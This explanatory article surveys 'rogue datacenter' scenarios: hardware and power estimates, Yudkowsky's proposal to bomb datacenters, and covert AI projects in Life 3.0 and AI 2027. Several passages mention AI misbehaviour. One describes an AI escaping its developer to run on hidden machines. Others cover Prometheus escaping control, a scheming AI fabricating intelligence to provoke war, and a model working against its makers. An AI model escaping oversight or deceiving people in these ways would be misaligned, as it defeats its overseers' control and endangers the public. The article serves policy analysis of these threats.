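# Rogue-datacenter scenarios in AI safety writing: hardware, secrecy and state response

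## What a datacenter for frontier AI consists of

In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a rogue datacenter is a computing facility running AI in breach of an agreement, in secret from other states, or outside human control. In the usual scenario, a government learns that a large stock of AI chips is running where it should not be and must decide how to respond before the machines produce something dangerous. The idea appears in fiction, forecasts and draft treaties.

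The phrase "rogue datacenter" covers three situations. In a treaty-breaking site, someone runs chips beyond a limit that states have agreed to place on AI development. In a covert project, which can exist without a treaty, a state or company hides its AI work from those who would stop or match it, and may break no law in doing so. In the third situation, an AI controls the computing, having escaped its developer to run on machines that no human overseer knows about. Inspectors might catch a treaty-breaker, whereas a covert project mainly has to fear foreign intelligence services, and an escaped AI may never put up a building. All three need the same equipment, and much of the argument over how plausible they are depends on facts about that equipment.

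### Chips, network, power and cooling

Frontier AI means the most capable current models. A developer makes such a model in a training run, a computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The size of a run is its number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Ostrovsky puts recent frontier runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP in *What you need to know about AI energy use*.

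The chips that do this work are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many multiplications at once. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, is the usual standard of comparison. It performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise. Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Huawei also design AI chips. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *Methodology*, the handbook to the research organisation Epoch AI's public database of large AI datacenters, defines a site's H100e as the total peak 8-bit speed of its AI chips divided by that of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

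At each step of a training run, every chip computes its own corrections to the model, and the chips have to exchange and combine these before the next step can begin. A chip sits idle while it waits for data, so builders pack the chips close together and join them with very fast links. A set of chips networked for one task is called a cluster. A developer can also spread one run over several distant sites, which is called distributed training. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that covers about half a square metre of floor. It holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter. At that density, 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks, which cover roughly 700 square metres, not counting the aisles between them. A large site's size comes mostly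 from the equipment that brings electricity in and takes heat out.

Nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses leaves as heat, because energy is conserved and chips neither store it, as a battery does, nor turn it into motion, as a motor does. A chip calculates by switching transistors on and off, which pushes small electric charges through material that resists them, and this resistance produces heat. The results leave the building as signals on a cable, which carry a negligible amount of energy. A site that takes in 100 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) therefore has to remove almost 100 MW of heat for as long as it runs, whatever software it uses.

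Fans and air conditioning cannot cool such dense racks. In a modern AI datacenter, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries the heat out of the computer rooms. Cooling towers or air-cooled chillers then commonly release it into the open air. Cooling towers evaporate some water, while air-cooled chillers blow outside air over coils of refrigerant and use far less water. Both usually stand outside the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them.

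The electricity comes from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both, usually with diesel generators as backup. Epoch AI has calculated how a datacenter full of Nvidia's GB200 systems uses power at peak operation. The other server components raise demand to 1.53 times that of the GPUs. Switches and management machines multiply this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The total is 2.44 times the GPUs' demand, so the GPUs use about 40% of the power. Published figures for a site's power can differ simply because some give IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, and others give facility power, which also includes cooling and losses, commonly another 20 to 40%.

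### The size of a training run

A short formula links the hardware to the size of the run:

training FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time in seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical computing capacity used for useful training arithmetic. The rest is lost to waiting for memory or the network, and to breakdowns.

Take 100,000 H100s at about 10¹⁵ operations per second each, assume a utilisation of 40%, and run them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

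100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's notes to its separate database of GPU clusters, multiplies the chips' rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the computing hardware. An H100 is rated at about 700 watts, so the computing hardware for 100,000 of them would draw about 130 MW (100,000 × 700 W × 1.82). Cooling and losses bring the facility's total to between 145 and 180 MW, depending on the building's efficiency. The computing hardware alone would use as much electricity as roughly 110,000 average American households.

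The result is proportional to the assumed 40% utilisation. It also depends on number format. Epoch AI believes that most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the total at the same utilisation. The example is still close to a real case. Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, brought a 140 MW datacenter online in 122 days. Epoch AI estimates that its Colossus 1 site in Memphis, Tennessee, had reached 100,000 H100e by September 2024. The company trained Grok 4 there on a cluster of about that size, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the example's assumptions, such a run would take 145 days.

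The formula multiplies the number of chips by training time, so a project with fewer chips can reach the same total by training for longer. With 10,000 H100s, the 90-day run in the example would take 900 days. How much that delay matters depends on the kind of rogue datacenter. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If that trend held, a covert project that spent 900 days on one run would finish with a model trained with about one-fiftieth as much compute as its rivals' latest. The delay would be much less of a disadvantage for a treaty-breaker whose rivals had all stopped.

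Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. A secret project could perhaps skip some of this work by copying published or stolen methods, but an estimate of its computing needs that counts only the final run will usually be too low.

### The largest sites in late 2026

The example was at the frontier in 2024, but by November 2026 the largest known site had almost fifteen times its computing capacity. The table lists the five largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's data, with a Chinese site for comparison.

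| Site | Owner of the chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | Capital cost | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (Memphis) | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | about $47 billion | 840 |
| New Carlisle (Indiana) | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | $39.3 billion | 1,270 |
| Stargate Abilene (Texas) | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion | 810 |
| Prometheus (Ohio) | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | about $26 billion | 880 |
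| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | about $24 billion | 830 |
| Horinger (Inner Mongolia) | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | $6.4 billion | 2,100 |

The exact costs for New Carlisle and Abilene come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, and the figures for Horinger come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The approximate costs use Epoch AI's general rate of $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. At that rate, the 100,000-chip example would cost a little under $5 billion. The last column is IT power divided by H100e.

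These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. They also describe capacity, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of that because some machines are idle or under maintenance. The owner of a large site may also divide its chips among many workloads, including answering users' requests, instead of using them all for one training run. If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for a single run, at the same speed and utilisation as in the example, the run would reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days.

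A gigawatt-scale datacenter takes about 2.1 years to build, by Epoch AI's current figure, though some companies have been much quicker. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* tracks that site using satellite images and company filings. Land clearing began next to an existing building in February 2025. The site had 239 MW of IT power in October 2025 and 946 MW in June 2026, sixteen months after the start. The company saved time by installing its own natural gas turbines, which it put just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Huawei's builders broke ground at Horinger in October 2023 and had the first building running in June 2025, with only 42 MW. Building quickly takes many workers. About 3,000 were on the Abilene site in July 2025.

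### Performance per watt

A given amount of computing requires less power each year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years. For future clusters whose chips do not exist yet, Epoch AI assumes a more cautious 26%. The record-holding sites fit the higher figure fairly well. Since mid-2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown about 3.3-fold a year and the record for IT power about 2.3-fold, so computing per unit of power has grown about 1.4-fold a year. The sample is small, and the agreement may be partly luck.

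Frontier developers have used these gains to build bigger sites, which draw more power every year. But a training run of fixed size needs less power as chips improve. The 100,000 H100e that took 130 MW of IT power with actual H100s would take about 84 MW with the chips at Colossus 2. Four more years of improvement would reduce that to between 22 and 34 MW, depending on which of the two rates holds. A treaty that relied on electricity use to detect forbidden runs would therefore have to keep lowering its threshold, and would have to lower it further as better training methods reached the same ability with fewer FLOP.

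Power use also depends on whose chips a builder can get. Horinger needs about two and a half times as much power per H100e as Colossus 2, so the same 100,000 H100e would take about 210 MW there. A project cut off from the best chips computes more slowly and also has to find more electricity and get rid of more heat, both of which make it easier to detect.

### Four questions for every case

For each scenario, and each real case that might test it, we can ask where the chips come from and what powers and cools them. Very few companies can make the chips. Partly for this reason, and because they doubt that anyone can count on finding secret datacenters, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips through the supply chain. A scenario that describes a hidden hall of machines but not its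 power station leaves out most of the facility.

Foreign satellites might detect a secret datacenter, and the electricity company, chip suppliers and thousands of construction workers might notice it too. Governments that learned of it could respond with anything from a diplomatic protest to an air strike, but the choice is harder because seeing the building does not show them what is happening inside. Even when companies have announced a datacenter and its location is publicly mapped, Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using the chips.

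## The 2023 call to bomb a rogue datacenter

The idea of an airstrike on a rogue datacenter entered public debate about AI on 29 March 2023, when TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. He thought the pause would be better than nothing, but he did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for far too little.

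### The argument of the article

Yudkowsky predicts that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than humans, using anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. He calls this "the obvious thing that would happen". He argues that nobody knows how to make an AI care about human life, and that a superhuman AI that did not care would use the matter we are made of for something else. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he says the first serious failure here would leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI research took more than sixty years to reach its 2023 level, and he thinks making a superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long.

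If the prediction is right, a dangerous datacenter anywhere threatens every country, and a ban that covers only some countries protects nobody. Yudkowsky therefore calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down all large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute allowed for training an AI, lowering the cap as better algorithms reduce the compute needed. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, member states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wants diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI takes priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop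 large training runs.

Yudkowsky gave no numerical threshold for a "large" cluster or training run. In his scenario, the country that builds the rogue datacenter defies an agreement among other states but never signed it, so the site does not break a treaty in the strict sense.

### What the airstrike takes for granted

The article assumes that the datacenter to be bombed would be large and in a single place. That was a fair description of frontier training in 2023, and it still is. But Yudkowsky's proposed cap on compute falls over the years while chips become more efficient, so the smallest forbidden run would need fewer and fewer chips. A country whose rivals had all stopped could also train slowly on fewer chips, or try to divide the work among several sites. The longer the moratorium lasted, the less its violators would need a large datacenter in one place.

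Intelligence services would also have to find the cluster before the training run ends, because a trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy to another building before the bombers arrive. If the cluster were built as fast as xAI's first Memphis site, a 90-day run would finish about seven months after the project started. In that time, analysts would have to notice the site and convince several governments, and diplomats would have to try and fail to stop the project. A ban on all large clusters would make part of the analysts' work easier, because the chips' presence would be a violation regardless of what they were computing.

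A strike that came in time would destroy chips and power equipment but not the knowledge of how to train the model, and a government that could buy or smuggle more chips could start again somewhere harder to hit. The length of the delay would depend mostly on whether GPU tracking, the other half of Yudkowsky's proposal, worked. If the AI had already copied itself elsewhere, the strike would do very little.

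Yudkowsky also assumes that the risk of escalation is worth taking. Most of the disagreement about this is over *p*, the probability that the datacenter, left alone, causes human extinction. Let *q* be the probability that bombing it starts a nuclear war. If the strike is certain to remove the danger and the two disasters are equally bad, bombing is the better choice whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Yudkowsky's *p* is close to 1, so he can accept almost any *q*. Someone who puts *p* at 5% should reject the strike if *q* is above 5%. But a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so it is less bad than extinction, which favours the strike. Any doubt that the strike would work counts against it.

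Effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, argued over this number within days of the article. Some thought a 10 or 20% chance of extinction would justify a response roughly this severe. Others thought it very unlikely that someone who put the chance at 10% should risk nuclear war over a training run. Both camps tended to use their estimate of the risk from AI in general, but the relevant figure is the risk from one particular datacenter after most of the world has stopped such runs.

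### Conventional weapons and advance warning

Some readers took Yudkowsky to be proposing nuclear strikes. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said he wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that would not stop their research. He denied this in a clarification two days after his article was published. He said he meant that states should destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The other side would then be the one to start any nuclear exchange, and he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. His article never calls for a nuclear launch. But the misreading is understandable, because the article puts preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange without saying who would start the exchange.

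To explain why he had raised the subject, Yudkowsky described a scenario in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that a large GPU cluster might kill everyone, and Russia starts to build one. Russia threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons and expects the allies to back down. But the allies fear the cluster more than the retaliation, so they bomb it, and war follows because Russia misjudged what they would do. Yudkowsky proposed that the allies announce well in advance exactly what they will attack and why, so that Russia never starts building. He added that this advice holds even if the allies are wrong about the danger, because their behaviour depends on what they believe.

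Three years later, Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a smaller country in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). In his scenario, North Korea, which he says has around fifty nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored datacenter. Diplomats tell its government that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless it is shut down. If the strike goes ahead, Yudkowsky does not expect a nuclear response, because North Korea's leaders would know how that would end for them, but he would order the strike even if he were less sure.

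Clear warnings can prevent a war caused by misunderstanding, but they are less useful when each side understands the other perfectly and neither will give way. Vice's other complaint was about such a case. An American airstrike on a Chinese datacenter, or a Chinese airstrike on one in Texas, would start a war whatever weapons the aircraft carried.

### The case against nuclear brinkmanship

One critic, an effective altruist, asked readers to imagine China making such a threat against the United States. Xi Jinping announces that AI is about to endanger humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombs Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply at under 1%, because American leaders would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in once would invite further ultimatums. They would be more likely to speed up their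 AI work and move it somewhere safe from bombs. When the six months ran out, China would have to either back down and lose its credibility or attack and risk a nuclear war, and neither choice would have reduced the danger from AI.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he was describing the last resort of a treaty, after diplomacy and probably sanctions, whereas the imagined ultimatum comes unexpectedly from one country. That difference matters when the holdout is small. A joint warning from Washington and Beijing would leave North Korea without a protector, and its government could see that both powers had accepted the same limits. But the critic had anticipated this reply and argued that if a major nuclear power stays out and will not negotiate, the coalition is in the same position as Xi in the example. So the proposal works best once the United States, China and probably Russia have all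 joined, which means most of the difficult diplomacy has to happen first.

The same critic doubted that such a world would need the threat. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also be frightened enough to spend trillions on safety research, and they could cut a holdout off from chips, trade and the internet. This is a persuasive case for trying sanctions before bombing, but it leaves open what to do if sanctions fail and the training run has a month to go. Another objection is that the intelligence could be wrong. Much as false claims about Iraqi weapons preceded the invasion of 2003, a scheming AI trying to start a war could fabricate evidence of a hidden cluster in Russia to provoke the coalition into attacking.

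Defenders of the idea also point to Israel, which bombed Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 without starting a war either time. Neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so the two strikes are weak evidence of what would happen if a state bombed a country that has them.

### The charge of incitement

Other critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He answered on 30 March 2023 that every law and every effective treaty ultimately rests on force, and that a writer who proposes one should say so. He thought this frankness helped opponents argue that the treaty's harms outweighed its benefits. He distinguished force that states use under known rules from unlawful force, though he accepted that lawful force can also be wrong.

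The accusation returned in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published that month, Yudkowsky condemned the attack and argued that such violence could not achieve its aim because a ban has to hold everywhere. Nvidia can sell all the AI chips it makes, so if one company collapsed, others would buy its share, and if one researcher died, another would make the same discovery a few months later. Stopping 5% of AI research would only delay extinction slightly. He also complained that opponents quote him as calling for "bombing datacenters", words he never wrote. He had meant that states should protect a ban that already worked, and he contrasted this with a man driving a truck bomb into one datacenter while all the others keep running.

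The charge is a weak objection to the 2023 article, because the passage about airstrikes is plainly addressed to governments. The later essay is more open to dispute. One commenter suggested that the attacker may have hoped to frighten other people out of the industry, and the point about replaceable executives does not answer this. Another reader accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante violence, but denied that states always supply it, since many of them use force capriciously. Yudkowsky's distinction is harder to defend when foreign bombers strike a country that never agreed to the rules, and he has to show that the strike would be lawful as well as announced.

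### Striking a country that has not signed

Yudkowsky concedes that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and he calls it extraordinary to declare an intention to strike a country that has not signed. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the obvious model for a ban on dangerous AI, was not enforced this way. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons, and no coalition bombed them for doing so.

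He offers Osirak as a precedent, and says that without the strike Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians dispute how much the strike achieved. It is a poor precedent for legality, because the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, relies instead on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter. But Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Lawyers who accept self-defence against an imminent attack would still have to stretch the idea to cover a machine that its owners do not intend as a weapon.

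The Security Council itself could authorise a strike, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto such a decision. The Council could therefore authorise a strike on North Korea only if all five allowed it, and could never authorise one on a permanent member. This leaves no lawful route in the cases where a strike would be most likely to start a nuclear war.

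### The demand in the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states the premise of the TIME article, and the remedy is again a worldwide ban backed by military force. The blogger Scott Alexander summarises the plan in his *Book Review* (2025). The leading countries sign a treaty against further AI progress, and an agency inspects anyone who gathers a large number of GPUs. States that defy the ban face the usual arms control measures, up to military strikes if necessary. If such a state threatens nuclear war, the coalition bombs its datacenters anyway.

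The main change is a numerical definition of "large". Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports a proposal to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, at a time when frontier runs used tens of thousands. Eight H100s with their supporting hardware draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly the consumption of nine American households. They would need about 3,000 years to complete a training run that 100,000 of them finish in 90 days. Such a low limit leaves a wide margin for algorithms to improve, and it makes it harder to assemble a forbidden cluster from many small purchases. Satellites can't find a single server in an office, and no government would bomb one, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on sales records and inspectors. Airstrikes remain an option against a state that builds a large cluster and refuses inspection.

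The book also goes further on research than Yudkowsky did in 2023, when he wanted to lower the cap on compute as algorithms improved. He and Soares now want to stop the improvement itself, and Transformer's *Book Review* quotes them as saying that it should not be legal to go on publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. If that ban held, large clusters would stay necessary for longer, and large clusters are easier to find. Alexander adds that Yudkowsky and Soares expect the regime to last for decades and weakly suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence and put the enhanced people to work on AI safety.

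The Spectator's *The end is nigh* repeated the old objection, warning that the plan would have a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war that would exterminate humanity before AI could. The reviewer also doubted that the superpowers would trust one another, or that China would accept an American attack on North Korea. Alexander was more sympathetic. He saw the plan as standard arms control, in which states must at least "credibly bluff" that they would use force, but he thought the authors hurt their cause by giving the strikes so much prominence. He wanted to read more about how they would get the major powers to agree to a ban. "Bluff" understates the proposal, however, because Yudkowsky wants governments to mean the threat, and his case for announcing it in advance assumes that they do.

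By September 2026, some people also advocated airstrikes on datacenters as a way to hold back a rival country. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, describes a report by a former national security official who wants the United States to consider bombing Chinese datacenters to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans at most mental work). The official acknowledges that this would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. The weapons would be conventional, as in Yudkowsky's version, but Yudkowsky had written in 2023 that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage.

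## Secret projects in Life 3.0 and AI 2027

A government may bomb a rival country's datacenter because it fears what the project there will produce, even if there is no treaty to enforce. That gives the people running the project a reason to hide it, so the rogue datacenter in this case is a covert project.

Two well-known stories describe secret AI projects. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about a company team that hides its AI from everyone. In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast written as a month-by-month narrative, China gathers its chips beside a nuclear power station. The stories differ most in how much hardware such a project needs, which largely determines whether anyone could keep it secret.

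### The team in Life 3.0

Tegmark's tale, which the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*, follows the Omega Team, researchers whose colleagues consider them harmless dreamers. They have built an AI called Prometheus that is very good at one task, programming other AIs. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday, on a cluster in a large air-conditioned room with no internet connection. By 2 p.m. it has redesigned itself four times and far exceeded their performance benchmarks.

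That night the team starts using programs written by Prometheus to do odd jobs on Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. It runs them on servers rented from Amazon and earns more than two dollars for every dollar of rent. The team limits this income to about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention. Animated films then bring in over $100 million a day within three months. The team uses part of the money to build large datacenters around the world through shell companies. Local people hear that these are solar-powered "green data centers", and the staff believe they are running an ordinary cloud business.

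Tegmark doesn't say how many chips the first cluster has or what powers it, but his account of the later datacenters is easier to check. At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, $100 million a day would pay for nearly a gigawatt of new capacity every year. Running a gigawatt of datacenters on solar power around the clock would take four or five gigawatts of panels, plus batteries, on roughly a hundred square kilometres of land. The Omegas hide who owns the datacenters and what the machines compute, but not the sites themselves, which would be too large to hide. Even Epoch AI often can't tell who is using an announced site, which makes this more believable. The chip purchases would be harder to disguise, because in 2026 a buyer of several hundred thousand AI chips would be among the largest customers of one of the few companies that make them.

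Governments do almost nothing in the story. The team's chief executive warns that powerful states would do virtually anything, "including kidnapping", to shut the project down or steal its code. But no intelligence service investigates the team's media company, even though it overtakes Netflix in two months with films from suppliers nobody has visited. Some people suspect that a powerful AI is behind it, but a publicity campaign is enough to distract them. The Omegas worry more about Prometheus itself than about governments. *Prometheus Wired*, Impett's review of the book, notes that Tegmark thinks the AI would be bound to escape their control eventually.

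### The zone at Tianwan

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Scott Alexander, who later reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rewrote the text to make it more readable. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, though their median estimates were later. *AI 2027* uses two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, to represent the leading AI companies in each country.

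In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. This is equivalent to 3 million H100 chips and includes some smuggled hardware. China's leader decides to catch up and begins to nationalise AI research. The government creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, on the coast of Jiangsu province, with a huge datacenter and secure housing and offices for researchers. More than 80% of the country's new AI chips go there. The zone has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world at least a year before it has the chips to use it.

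According to the notes to AI 2027, in February 2027 the zone holds the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips, which is 40% of China's AI compute, and draws 2 gigawatts. By August it holds the equivalent of 5 million and draws 4 gigawatts. It then has 60% of China's AI compute, and China has 10% of the world's, so the zone has about 6% of the world's. A summary on the AI 2027 website puts the zone's share at 10%, apparently by counting all of China's chips. At that point OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute, and all American companies together have 70%.

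AI 2027's forecast of China's share of the world's AI compute was good. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that borrows from AI 2027, gives 11% as a plausible current share and cites an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15% of the performance in its dataset, which covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total. In AI 2027's hardware supplement, also titled *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) gets about 13% for 2027 by including chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore, that Chinese companies probably use.

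Concentrating those chips in one place is a much bolder assumption. Huawei's site at Horinger had 81,000 H100e in November 2026, and the zone has about 25 times as many only three months later. Observers also disagree about whether Beijing wants such a project. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic points out that an earlier Chinese AI "megaproject" spent only $300 million and ended up funding dozens of small research projects. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues instead that artificial general intelligence is a top priority of the Party's increasingly centralised planning.

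The post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* also criticises the scenario's treatment of Chinese chips, saying that Dean's section on chip production almost completely ignores China, although Huawei can now link 384 of its chips into one fast system. The criticism is only partly fair, because the scenario's notes count 2 million Huawei chips towards China's total. But the scenario may underestimate how much power these chips use. In August 2027 the zone needs 800 watts per H100e, slightly less than Colossus 2, whose owner can buy the best American chips. Horinger needs 2,100 watts. At that rate, 5 million H100e would take more than 10 gigawatts, more than any nuclear plant in the world produces. Newer Huawei chips and smuggled Nvidia ones would reduce the power needed per H100e, but perhaps not to 800 watts.

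### What Washington knows about the zone

China guards the zone but does not hide it. When Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, the American president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent. Washington knows where the zone is, but the attacks do little immediate damage because the zone is cut off from outside networks. In August the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan for "kinetic attacks on Chinese datacenters", as a last resort if the American lead is in danger. In the same month, American diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, and the narrator remarks that major datacenters are, in principle, hard to miss. In October OpenBrain's managers still regard a strike as extreme and unlikely.

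The research inside the zone is secret. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on espionage and hacking, estimates how many people with access to each project's most valuable research secretly work for the other side. At DeepCent, it estimates 3 of 400 in December 2026. China then moves its researchers into the zone and watches them closely, and it removes the last American source in May 2027. China's last source at OpenBrain stays in place until August. These numbers are rough guesses, which Dean made by starting from the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project and adjusting it using a poll of ten people at a security workshop. On average, the respondents gave a 32% chance that a Chinese government project with 200 top researchers would contain a spy or a coerced insider, and a 51% chance for an American one.

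If Dean is right about the timing, the Pentagon plans its strike three months after the United States loses its last source inside. The Pentagon knows exactly where the buildings are but has to guess how close DeepCent is to a breakthrough, so it has great difficulty judging whether a strike is necessary or already too late.

In *AI 2027*, the American project is in some ways more secretive than the Chinese one. OpenBrain tells only about 200 of its own researchers and 50 officials what its new model can do, and even Britain doesn't know. The secret lasts until October 2027, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that a later model may be working against its makers.

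### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a country could not escape the dangers of an AI race by racing in secret. They address people who want the United States to be first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work. The case for racing assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that other governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that China and Russia would then see an American ASI project as a threat to their survival, because ASI could make their nuclear deterrents useless. They might therefore attack the project's datacenters before it was finished.

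Katzke and Futerman consider how a state racing to build ASI could avoid an attack by its rivals. The rivals might not attack if they don't realise how important ASI is, but the case for racing assumes that they do. They might also hold back if they expect to win, but that requires a close race, which the United States could lose. The remaining possibility is to keep the project secret, which Katzke and Futerman call "likely impossible given the scale required".

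Even if a datacenter is too large to hide, rivals still have to recognise what it is for. Dean's figures for OpenBrain suggest this could be difficult, although Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In 2024 the leading company uses about 33% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for internal work such as experiments and generating training data. By late 2027, serving customers takes 13% and internal work 63%. Most of the company's compute now goes to building superintelligence, but from the outside its datacenters still look like those of a business with paying customers. A rival might miss the change or come to suspect every large datacenter, and neither mistake would make the race safer.

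### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) assume that the American government takes over the private sector's AI compute and spends as large a share of GDP as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP at its peak, equal to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo cost about 0.8%, or $244 billion. By extending the trend in Nvidia's sales, they estimate that the project could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027.

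They conclude that such a project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The usual formula gives almost the same result for a 100-day run with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation:

27 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The table compares this project with the zone in *AI 2027* and two real sites. The real sites' figures cover IT power only.

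| Project | H100e | Power (GW) | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 | 0.17 | 2,100 |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 1.25 | 840 |
| Zone in *AI 2027*, February 2027 | 2,000,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Zone in *AI 2027*, August 2027 | 5,000,000 | 4 | 800 |
| American national project in Berg and Ho, end of 2027 | 27,000,000 | 7.4 | 270 |

The zone has less than a fifth of the chips that Berg and Ho think the United States could gather, a reasonable number for a country that is short of chips. OpenBrain's total of 15 to 20 million H100e across all its sites by the end of 2027 is also below their estimate.

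Berg and Ho's power figure looks too low, however. It implies 270 watts per H100e, about half of what Dean expects for the average datacenter in 2027. They include the 40% utilisation in their power calculation, apparently assuming that a chip doing 40% of its possible arithmetic draws only 40% of its full power. But a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of electricity. At Dean's 550 watts, 27 million H100e would need about 15 gigawatts, roughly twice the output of the largest nuclear plant in their comparison.

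Berg and Ho leave open how secret their project would be, and they don't predict that it will happen. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that preliminary experiments would be hard to speed up with more money. But their method of gathering the chips would be very hard to conceal, because customers of Microsoft, Google and Amazon would notice within days if the government took over most of the companies' compute.

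### Factories and smaller clusters

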